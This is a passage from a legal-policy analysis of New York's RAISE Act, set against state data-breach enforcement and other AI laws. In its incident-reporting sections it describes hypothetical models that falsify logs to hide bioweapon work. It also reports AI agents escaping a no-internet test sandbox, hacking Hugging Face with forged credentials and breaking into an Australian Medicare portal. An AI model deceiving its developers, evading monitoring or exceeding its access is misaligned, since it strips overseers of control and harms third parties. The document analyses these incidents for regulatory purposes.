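The payments were not proportional to the number of people affected. Travelers paid nearly $390 for each affected New Yorker and GEICO about $84, while OrthopedicsNY paid less than $1 per person. Insurers can afford to pay more than medical practices, but DFS's involvement probably matters too. In October 2022 DFS fined EyeMed $4.5 million for the same breach that the attorney general had settled for $600,000. DFS was enforcing a regulation that specifically requires multi-factor login, which left EyeMed less room to argue than the SHIELD Act's requirement of "reasonable" safeguards did.

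Several recent agreements make part of the payment depend on later security improvements. Refuah Health Center, which the New York Attorney General investigated under section 899-bb after a 2021 breach, owed $450,000, but the state suspended $100,000 on condition that Refuah spend $1.2 million on its security program, according to DataGuidance. In the most extreme case, Perry Johnson owes 97 percent of its $10 million settlement only if it fails to make the required changes.

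The attorney general could use this kind of partly suspended penalty under the RAISE Act, which gives her no express power to seek an injunction. A developer facing a $3 million penalty might pay $1 million and owe the rest only if it failed to hire outside testers. But the remaining $2 million would be a weak threat to a company with billions in revenue.

A company may also run out of money to pay a settlement. The states' settlement with 23andMe's bankruptcy trustee recognized $150 million in claims, but the court limited recovery to $18 million because the company had other creditors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026). CNHI reports that New York's share was just over $705,000. The new security duties went to the nonprofit that had taken over 23andMe's genetic data. If an AI developer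 failed, the attorney general would likewise want the next owner of its model weights to take on its security duties.

### Where the comparison with AI safety holds

Section 899-bb and the RAISE Act both leave the details to the company and allow for outside standards. A data security case can depend on what similar businesses do, and a frontier AI framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices".

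The attorney general is likely to enforce the SHIELD Act and the RAISE Act after something has gone wrong, although neither law requires her to wait for harm. Her data security cases have overwhelmingly followed breaches, and the RAISE Act gives her few ways other than an incident to learn that a company skipped a precaution.

The comparison with data security is much weaker on what counts as a good precaution. Security specialists have thousands of breaches to learn from, and multi-factor login protects a clinic much as it protects an insurer. AI developers have no similar history of catastrophes, so it would be easier to contradict a witness who testified that a developer should have run more biological tests than one who testified that a clinic should have encrypted its records.

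The legal standards differ too, since Section 899-bb holds a company to an outside standard of reasonableness, while the RAISE Act mostly holds a developer to its own framework. In the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the chapter amendment, the legislature expects developers to take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But the sections that create duties do not repeat the phrase, so the attorney general cannot sue a developer under the Act just for being careless.

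Suppose one developer promises to run five biological tests before each release but runs four, while another promises one test and runs it. Only the first has broken its framework, although it knows more about its model. Under a standard of reasonable safety, the second would be the more likely defendant.

### The incentive to write vague frameworks

Each specific promise in the first developer's framework gives the company another way to break the law, so its safest framework is one that commits it to as little as the Act allows. The public could end up worse off than before if developers that used to volunteer precise commitments replaced them with general ones.

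A company can also protect itself by writing exceptions into its framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A framework could similarly let the chief executive approve a release despite a failed test. Such clauses can be clear, and a company that uses them still complies with its framework.

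The Act's list of ten topics limits what a developer can leave out. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a framework with no such thresholds would be hard to defend. Other topics are easier to satisfy with little detail. For example, a developer that rarely uses outside assessors could describe that practice accurately in two sentences.

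The requirement to describe each topic "in detail" is a better safeguard against vagueness, and the attorney general could establish what it requires in two ways. First, she could compare developers' frameworks. If four large developers named their tests and thresholds and a fifth wrote only that it tested "rigorously", the other four would be good evidence of what a detailed description looks like. Her office uses common security practices in a similar way to judge what is reasonable. Second, she could subpoena the company's internal procedures. If staff followed a 60-page testing manual and the published framework summarized it in a paragraph, she could argue that the company had not described in detail how it "handles" the risk. The developer would answer that the Act lets it withhold trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify those redactions. Neither argument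 would help much against a framework that describes weak safeguards in detail.

DFS could reduce the problem by adopting rules under section 1429. A rule might require every framework to name the tests a company uses, the scores that trigger extra safeguards and the people who can approve exceptions. The EyeMed fines suggest that this would help, since a specific requirement is easier to enforce than a general one. A rule that set a minimum level of safety would be easier to challenge, because section 1429 allows rules that "implement" the Act, and a developer would argue that DFS was adding a duty the legislature had left out.

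Legislators who want minimum requirements can write them into the law. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have ordered a Commerce Department official to make rules within 180 days on minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Its sponsor has since revised the bill, and Congress has not passed it. New York's RAISE Act does not order DFS to make such rules.

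Developers also have their own reasons to be specific. Business customers may want to know what a company tests for, and a developer that deletes an important commitment has to justify the change publicly. These pressures are strongest for companies that already have detailed frameworks and customers who read them. A new company can start with a vague document and never have to explain a deletion.

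Vague wording may also protect a company less as industry standards become more definite. EyeMed's general promise to follow industry standards still counted against it, because by 2020 those standards clearly included better login controls. A developer that promises to follow "industry best practice" for biological testing commits to little today, but the same promise could require much more in five years if developers settle on a common set of tests.

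One of the ten topics a framework must cover already has established standards: how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The weights are computer files, so the usual controls of multi-factor login, encryption, monitoring and vendor supervision apply. Section 899-bb does not cover the weights, because they are not private information about a person. But if a framework promised "industry-standard" protection and an employee could copy the weights with only a password, the attorney general could sue over the broken promise even if nobody stole anything. Her lawyers have made nearly the same case against clinics and insurers for years.

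## Penalties for late breach notices and the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline

New York has required businesses to report data breaches since 2005, and the attorney general has penalized several that took months or years to do so. The RAISE Act will give AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents so narrowly that the best-known AI security failures of 2026 might not have counted.

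### The breach notification law

Section 899-aa of the General Business Law covers any business that owns or licenses computerized private information about New Yorkers. New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025) gives the current text. After a breach, the business must notify each New York resident whose information an intruder obtained or probably obtained. It must also notify the attorney general, the Department of State and the State Police, as well as DFS if DFS's cybersecurity regulation covers the business. A vendor holding data for someone else must notify the data's owner.

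Businesses must notify people within 30 days of discovering a breach, unless a law enforcement agency asks them to wait. Governor Hochul signed that limit into law on 21 December 2024, according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart*. Before then, businesses had to give notice in "the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", and could take the time needed to determine the scope of the breach and restore their systems. Alston & Bird's *New York Amends Data Breach Notification Law with Immediate Implications* explains that the amendment removed this allowance. EyeMed took almost three months to start notifying people in 2020, which would miss the current deadline.

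The penalties are modest. A court can impose one only if the business broke the law knowingly or recklessly. The maximum is $5,000 or $20 for each missed notice, whichever is greater, and the per-notice amount is capped at $250,000. A business reaches that cap at 12,500 missed notices, so hiding a breach from 10 million New Yorkers carries the same maximum penalty. The court can also award damages for people's losses and order the business to comply. Since section 899-aa preserves other remedies, the attorney general can add claims under the general fraud and deception laws, which have no such cap.

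The RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a large AI developer's first failure to report is four times the cap in section 899-aa, and the attorney general does not have to prove that the developer acted knowingly or recklessly. The Act's good-faith exception covers public statements but not missed reports, so a developer that honestly but unreasonably decided it had nothing to report could still owe a penalty.

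Section 899-aa is better suited than the RAISE Act to concealed breaches in one respect. The attorney general must sue within three years of learning of the violation or receiving the company's notice, whichever comes first. She also cannot sue more than six years after the company discovered the breach, unless the company took steps to hide it. The RAISE Act has no such exception for concealment.

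### Late notices and concealed breaches

| Company | Learned of the breach | Gave notice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, first breach | September 2014 | February 2015 | $20,000 |
| Uber, second breach | November 2016 | November 2017 | $148 million, including about $5.1 million for New York |
| Zoetop, owner of Shein | July 2018 | Never told most of those affected | $1.9 million |
| Wojeski & Company | July 2023 | November 2024 | $60,000 |
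| Delta Dental (DFS case) | July 2023 | December 2023, to DFS | $2.25 million |

Less than a year after Uber settled with New York over its late notice of a data breach, a second breach began. Hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet, and told the public only after a new chief executive took over. All 50 states and the District of Columbia settled with Uber over the breach in 2018. A federal jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding the breach.

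In 2018, hackers stole the login details of 39 million accounts at Shein, an online clothing store run by Zoetop. Zoetop announced that the breach had affected only 6.42 million customers, contacted only a fraction of the account holders, and did not reset the passwords of the rest. The New York attorney general's 2022 settlement with the company concerned false statements and weak security as well as missing notices. A developer that reported an AI incident on time but understated it could face a similar combination of claims.

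The accounting firm Wojeski discovered a ransomware attack on 28 July 2023. In May 2024 it learned that an employee of a company it had hired to investigate the attack had improperly accessed client data. It did not tell clients about either breach until November 2024, more than 15 months after it discovered the first. The first breach affected 4,726 New Yorkers and the second affected 267, according to the office's announcement, reproduced in *Attorney General James Announces Settlement with Wojeski & Company Accounting Firm* (Dissent, 2025). At $20 per missed notice, the maximum penalty would have been just under $100,000. The firm paid $60,000, which also covered its failure to encrypt Social Security numbers.

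The attorney general's office has penalized companies for late notice alone, as in the first Uber case, but the penalties were very small. The larger payments came from companies that hid a breach or lied about its size. If the office followed this pattern, an AI developer that reported a few days late but told the truth would probably face a small penalty, if any. The RAISE Act also ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, which gives a court a reason to treat late but honest reports differently from concealment.

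### DFS and Delta Dental

The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) already enforces a cybersecurity regulation that requires banks, insurers and other firms it supervises to report certain incidents within 72 hours. It brought a case against two Delta Dental insurance companies that waited for certainty before reporting.

On 1 June 2023 the companies learned of suspicious activity in MOVEit, a file transfer program that criminals were attacking around the world. On 6 July they found evidence that intruders had taken files. A forensic review that ended on 27 November found that the intruders had taken about 60,000 files, and the companies told DFS on 15 December. They missed the deadline by more than five months counting from 6 July, or by more than two weeks counting from the end of the review.

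The companies agreed in April 2026 to pay $2.25 million for late notice, poor data retention practices and the lack of an adequate incident response plan. WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026) concludes that DFS expects a firm to report promptly even if its forensic investigation is still under way. According to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026), DFS acknowledged that the companies had investigated promptly, but this did not excuse the late notice.

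DFS staff will probably apply this view of deadlines to the AI incident reports they receive. But only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a late report, and she would have to prove in court when the 72 hours began.

The complaint about Delta Dental's response plan also has a parallel in the RAISE Act, which requires a framework to cover incident response. If a framework did not explain who decides whether to report an incident, and how quickly, the attorney general could argue that it was deficient before any incident occurred.

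### Which incidents count

The four kinds of critical safety incident have very different thresholds. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Incident | Harm required | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights | Death or bodily injury | Thieves use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Thieves copy the weights and sell them |
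| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A model acting without supervision carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment | The same attack destroys $900 million of equipment |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | An escaped model interferes with factory machinery and injures a worker | An escaped model breaks into a company and deletes its files |
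| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | A model falsifies its logs to hide work on a biological weapon | A model falsifies its logs to hide that it skipped a routine software test |

Stolen weights or loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured, and the Act does not say that the injury must be serious. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass harm, so it seems to materialize only when harm on that scale occurs, and by then the state would probably know without a report.

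Only the deception category could give the state an early warning, and its conditions are hard to apply in three days. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a company often needs more information to tell whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown. They argue that incident reporting is meant to produce that information, so a law should not require a company to have it before reporting.

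### When the 72 hours begin

The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A court would more likely start the clock at whichever came first. A developer might argue that it can choose the later date, but that reading would make the second starting point useless, because a company would normally have the facts before it reached a conclusion.

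The following example shows how much this matters. A large developer uses a frontier model for its own biology research in March 2027.

- **Monday 1 March, 10 a.m.:** A monitoring tool flags gaps in the model's activity logs.
- **Tuesday 2 March, 4 p.m.:** An engineer finds signs that the model deleted the entries to hide forbidden work on a dangerous pathogen. She tells her manager.
- **Wednesday 3 March:** Another team blames a storage fault.
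- **Thursday 4 March, 3 p.m.:** A test rules out the storage fault.
- **Wednesday 10 March, noon:** A safety committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.
- **Friday 12 March, noon:** The company reports it to DFS.

The company would argue that the clock started when the committee reached its conclusion, which would give it until noon on Saturday 13 March. The attorney general would argue that it started on Thursday 4 March, when the innocent explanation stopped being plausible. That would put the deadline at 3 p.m. on Sunday 7 March, almost five days before the report. Even if the company persuaded a court to move the deadline to Monday because it fell on a weekend, the report would still have been late.

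Monday 1 March is too early, since gaps in a log can have many causes. Tuesday is arguable, because the engineer had evidence and a reasonable belief does not require certainty. But if another competent team had a plausible alternative explanation that it could test within two days, a judge might hesitate to penalize the company for running the test, so Thursday is the attorney general's safest date.

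The company might argue that the committee did not know what the engineer knew. This defense would probably fail, because New York courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If it succeeded, a developer could postpone its deadline by keeping bad news from senior staff.

To prove the date, the attorney general would want the time of the original alert, the engineer's message, the results of Thursday's test, and the committee's agenda and minutes. An early draft of the DFS report would be especially useful, because whoever wrote it must have thought the incident was reportable. The company might claim attorney-client privilege over legal advice about whether to report, but the privilege would not cover the underlying logs and test results.

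The RAISE Act does not expressly require developers to keep incident records. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that a developer redacts from its published documents. If a company's chat system deleted messages after 30 days, evidence of an incident might disappear before anyone outside the company knew to ask for it. DFS could issue a rule requiring developers to keep incident records.

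Reporting early has few drawbacks. Under the New York State Senate's text of the Act, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can amend the report later, and the report is exempt from public records requests. A cautious company could therefore have filed on Friday 5 March and explained that its staff still disagreed. But it might hesitate to write down why the incident qualifies, in case a plaintiff's lawyer later obtained the report.

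The 24-hour rule for emergencies instead applies when a developer "discovers" that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, with no mention of reasonable belief. During an internal dispute, the developer could argue that it had not yet discovered such a risk. The more urgent deadline could therefore start later than the ordinary one, which legislators probably did not intend.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

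In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing.

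The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but Arnold and Llerena tested the incident against its definition, which is identical in California and Illinois. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have just used every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability. They thought the hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk.

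California's authorities seem to have reached the same conclusion. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the hack serious enough to require a report. A spokesperson for the emergency office that receives such reports told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". DFS and New York's courts need not follow California's interpretation, but a developer would cite it.

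The case for reporting grew stronger in August, after Arnold and Llerena had written. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents using forged credentials inside the company's own systems, which looks much more like deception of the developer. Some of the misconduct also happened during training in May and June, outside any test of hacking ability. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, and the attorney general could cite that phrase as evidence that the company saw an increased risk. The RAISE Act lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe, and this was an unsupervised cyberattack on a real company. She would have a plausible, though not easy, case that OpenAI had to report.

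She would also have to choose a starting time. OpenAI's account gives several candidates:

- **Late May:** an internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage.
- **19 July:** a security alert leads to a wider investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.
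- **21 July:** it discloses its involvement publicly.

OpenAI announced the incident publicly well within 72 hours if the period began on 20 July, although a public announcement is not a report to DFS. If the period began in late May, the company was almost two months late. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. That would be a weak defense if the team's knowledge counts as the company's. But the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face in May, so the facts at that point supported a much narrower belief about what had gone wrong.

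### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew of it. Australia's prime minister said the notice took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

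The delay looks worse than the one at Hugging Face, but the case for a duty to report under the RAISE Act would be weaker. The agent hurt nobody, and according to the published account, if it deceived anything, it was a server in Australia, not OpenAI. OpenAI may have lost control of the agent, but the Act's definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI probably would not have had to report the incident.

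If the incident had qualified, the 72 hours would have started by 12 August, and the email would have arrived almost four weeks after the deadline. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The evidence had been in its records since June, but the 72 hours would not have started then, because a developer does not "learn" facts from logs that nobody has read. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report than one that checks its agents every day. If the company promised prompt monitoring in its framework and didn't do it, the attorney general could sue over the broken promise.

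The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and no one at the agency noticed it for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent it. New York will have a dedicated reporting channel at DFS, which should prevent the first delay, but DFS will also have to pass reports to the attorney general quickly to prevent the second.

### Incidents below the threshold

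Many AI incidents are likely to fall below the threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and that none of the breakouts triggered California's law.

The attorney general may still hear about such an incident from its victim. If an AI agent stole New Yorkers' medical records from a hospital, section 899-aa would require the hospital to notify her within 30 days, but the agent's developer might not have to report the theft to the state.

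New York's attorney general could also sue without relying on the reporting duty, as California did on 16 November 2026. California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations. The closest New York laws are section 349 and Executive Law 63(12).

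Arnold and Llerena would rather widen the reporting duty to cover thefts of weights and losses of control that harm nobody, with more relaxed deadlines for less urgent incidents. DFS may be able to do some of this under its rulemaking power. It could leave the legislature's definition and the 72-hour deadline alone and ask for a separate quarterly list of near misses, to avoid the objection that it was rewriting the definition.

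## Enforcement of New York's first laws specific to AI

New York already regulates some everyday uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and software that sets prices. The attorney general can enforce these laws, and how she does so is the closest evidence of how her office will handle the RAISE Act. There is little evidence so far, because the oldest law had been in force for only 13 months by early December 2026, and the last three measures in the table had not yet taken effect.

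| Law | Main duty | Start date | Maximum penalty | What the office has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion law | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; tell users they are talking to a machine | 5 November 2025 | $15,000 a day | Public warning; no known suit |
| Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Tell shoppers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price | 10 November 2025 | $1,000 per violation | Consumer alert; demand for records from Instacart |
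| Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act | Disclose AI-generated performers in advertisements | 9 June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 | No known action |
| SAFE for Kids Act | No addictive feeds or night notifications for minors without parental consent | 25 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation | Final rules |
| Chatbot features law | Keep 12 kinds of feature away from minors | 1 January or June 2027 | $25,000 per violation | Not yet in force |
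| Surveillance pricing ban | Stop using personal data to charge people different prices, with some exceptions | Not yet signed | Not yet law | Helped write the bill |

### AI companions

AI companions simulate human relationships, such as by posing as a friend or romantic partner, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Their operators must look for signs that a user is considering suicide or self-harm and refer that person to a crisis service. They must also tell users that the companion is not human, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the attorney general can seek injunctions and fines, and that the fines pay for suicide prevention.

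After 67 days of daily penalties, a company could owe more than the RAISE Act's $1 million maximum for a first violation. The duties are also easier to check than a developer's internal testing. An investigator can use a chatbot for three hours to see whether it gives the required reminder, and can send messages suggesting that a user is in danger to see how it responds.

As the law took effect, James said she would not hesitate to hold companies accountable for unsafe AI products, WSHU (2025) reported. Her office does not appear to have sued anyone under it since.

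The office has acted against one well-known companion company, Character.AI, but in bankruptcy court and alongside other states. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). After the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general asked in October 2026 for protections for children and users' data in any sale of the business. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that James was among them. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the states feared that a buyer would lift those restrictions.

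### The pricing law and Instacart

Under the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a company that uses a shopper's personal data to set the price it shows them must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Personal data includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or device, as Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* explains. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and give it time to fix the violation.

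Five days before the law took effect, James issued a consumer alert asking New Yorkers to report companies that hid the practice (Cox, *AG James Sounds Alarm on Secret Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). The first known target was the grocery delivery company Instacart. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and other nonprofits published a study in which Instacart showed shoppers different prices for the same groceries at the same store. The total for an identical grocery list varied by an average of 7 percent (Insurance Journal, *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*, 2026). Instacart said in December that it had stopped its price experiments.

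The Attorney General's office wrote to Instacart on 8 January 2026. It asked for records of the price experiments and for the screens on which customers saw the disclosure, and gave the company until 29 January to respond. It also warned that the disclosure must appear near the prices, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document “Price Experiments”* (2026). Consumer Reports says the office requested Instacart's agreements with 14 retailers and brands, including Costco and Coca-Cola.

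The study alone could not prove a violation. If Instacart had assigned prices at random, without using personal data, the law would not have required a notice. The office therefore needed the company's records to learn how it had set the prices. In a RAISE Act investigation into a developer's testing, the office could similarly need the developer's records to prove a violation.

In April, Skadden's *State AGs Take the Lead on Key Consumer Protection Issues* (2026) still described the matter as an investigation, and the office does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

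### The retailers' First Amendment challenge

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued James on 2 July 2025 to block the pricing law. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and the retailers argued that New York was forcing them to criticize their own prices. In its complaint, the National Retail Federation (2025) called the notice a "misleading and controverted government-scripted opinion". It also argued that the state had no evidence that algorithmic pricing harms consumers, and that the law arbitrarily exempted large parts of the economy.

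The outcome depended heavily on which legal test the court applied:

- **The *Zauderer* test**, from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. A state can require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The New York Attorney General (2026) argued for this test.
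- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires the state to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest without restricting or compelling more speech than necessary. The National Retail Federation (2026) argued that the law failed this test.
- **Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and few laws survive it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued for it when the case reached the appeals court.

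On 8 October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, applied the lenient test and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the retailers could not file it again and had to appeal. He held that the notice was factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to the state's interest in informing consumers, according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge*.

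The state's strongest point is that the notice is literally true whenever the law requires it. The retailers mainly object to what it implies. A shopper who receives a personalized discount might read the notice as a warning that the store is overcharging her. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, makes this objection in its *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), which calls the notice "large and ominous". The privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that the First Amendment allows New York to make companies tell people when they use personal data to set prices. EPIC describes the practice as an attempt to find the highest price each person would pay.

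The retailers also argued on appeal that Rakoff chose the test too early. He ruled on a motion to dismiss, before either side had to produce evidence of how shoppers understand the notice. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, received the main briefs in January and February 2026 but does not appear to have ruled.

### Whether the same argument threatens the RAISE Act

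An AI developer could use the retailers' argument against its duty to publish a frontier AI framework, and in some ways its case would be stronger. The pricing notice is a single factual sentence next to an offer of sale, whereas a framework is a long document that need not advertise anything. The developer could argue that the framework isn't commercial speech, so the lenient test should not apply. It could add that claims about catastrophic AI risk are controversial, since experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

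New York would reply that a developer writes its own framework, describing its practices in its own words, whereas the retailers objected to a government script. The Second Circuit has also applied the lenient test to disclosures that protect public health. In 2009 it let New York City require chain restaurants to post calorie counts, a rule the city had adopted largely to reduce obesity.

The state's answer is again stronger for test results than for risk thresholds, which resemble the opinions at issue in the challenge to California's content moderation law. The transparency reports may therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than some parts of the framework. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the attorney general could also lose her claim that a developer broke its own promises.

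The Second Circuit's reasoning could matter as much as its result. If the court agrees with Rakoff that the lenient test clearly applies, New York could seek early dismissal of a challenge to the RAISE Act. If the court holds that evidence is needed first, the same challenge could take much longer. The office did not enforce the pricing law while the case was before Rakoff, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. The case was before him for 14 weeks. A suit filed in January 2027 could delay enforcement of the RAISE Act into the spring if the office again agreed to wait or a court ordered it to.

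Free speech objections have already stopped one AI disclosure bill in New York. On 20 November 2026 Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output "may be inaccurate". She objected that it covered every system regardless of context, even those producing artistic content that nobody expects to be factual (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds. Developers clearly regard compelled speech as a useful argument against disclosure requirements, although a veto is not a legal ruling and the RAISE Act is much narrower than the vetoed bill.

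### Synthetic performers and social media feeds

The Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act requires advertisers to disclose when they knowingly use an AI-generated performer in place of a human one. The Attorney General's office named it among the laws it can use against AI harms, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The office has announced no case in the six months since the act took effect. A case could be useful to AI developers even though the penalties are small. Both this law and the RAISE Act raise the penalty after a first violation, so a court that had to count violations under the advertising law might explain what makes one "subsequent".

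The SAFE for Kids Act, which Hochul signed in June 2024, concerns algorithms that choose what users see on social media. The attorney general has not yet enforced it because it takes effect 180 days after her office finalizes the rules. The office proposed them on 15 September 2025 and took comments until 1 December. Newsday reported at the time that the rules would probably take effect in summer or fall 2026. The office released the final version on 28 July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), so the law will take effect in January 2027.

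The finished rules cover platforms on which algorithmic feeds account for at least 20 percent of user activity, as Crowell's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) explains. For age checks, the office set out how to judge whether a method is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy, rather than picking a technology, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). A similar approach could work for AI safety tests, but DFS, not the attorney general, has the power to write RAISE Act rules. Her office's slow pace is therefore weak evidence of how long DFS will take. A delay at DFS would also matter less, because the RAISE Act takes effect whether or not DFS has written any rules.

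Opponents may still challenge the SAFE for Kids rules. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues in its statement *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that courts have already overturned similar laws in other states.

### Chatbots for minors

On 28 October 2026 Hochul signed a law that goes well beyond the companion law. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that operators must keep away from users under 18. They include plainly dangerous output, such as messages that promote suicide or encourage secrecy, and features common in ordinary chatbots, such as flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. The law covers most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must treat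 users as minors until an age check shows otherwise.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, injunctions, the surrender of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. She can also write rules, including ones that ban more features. Her powers over companies whose chatbots flatter children will therefore be much stronger than her powers under the RAISE Act over developers that skip bioweapons tests.

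The law's start date is unclear. The bill sets it at 1 January 2027, but the attorney general gave June 2027 when announcing the ASSET Unit, which StateScoop reports will help enforce the chatbot laws. A chapter amendment delaying the law could explain the difference.

Supporters include Common Sense Media, a child safety group whose founder called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. But several of the banned categories are broad or undefined, Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child, according to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*.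 Tech:NYC says the law could restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that its vague language raises First Amendment concerns.

The attorney general could resolve some of these doubts by issuing rules or by pursuing obvious violations first. Her choice would test her judgment on AI better than the pricing law has, because this law gives her much more discretion.

### Surveillance pricing

In June 2026, the legislature passed a broader pricing bill that would largely ban the practice companies currently only have to disclose (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). The attorney general's office helped write the bill and lobbied for it. The Business Council of New York State, which launched a six-figure campaign against the bill, argues that its wording would also prevent some discounts. James's office disputes that reading.

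Hochul was still deciding on the state bill as of 19 November, according to Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, and appears not to have acted by early December. She has until the end of the year. New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. The state bill suggests that the attorney general's office treats a disclosure law as a first step, because the office was asking legislators for a ban within months of starting to enforce the pricing notice.

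### The habits visible so far

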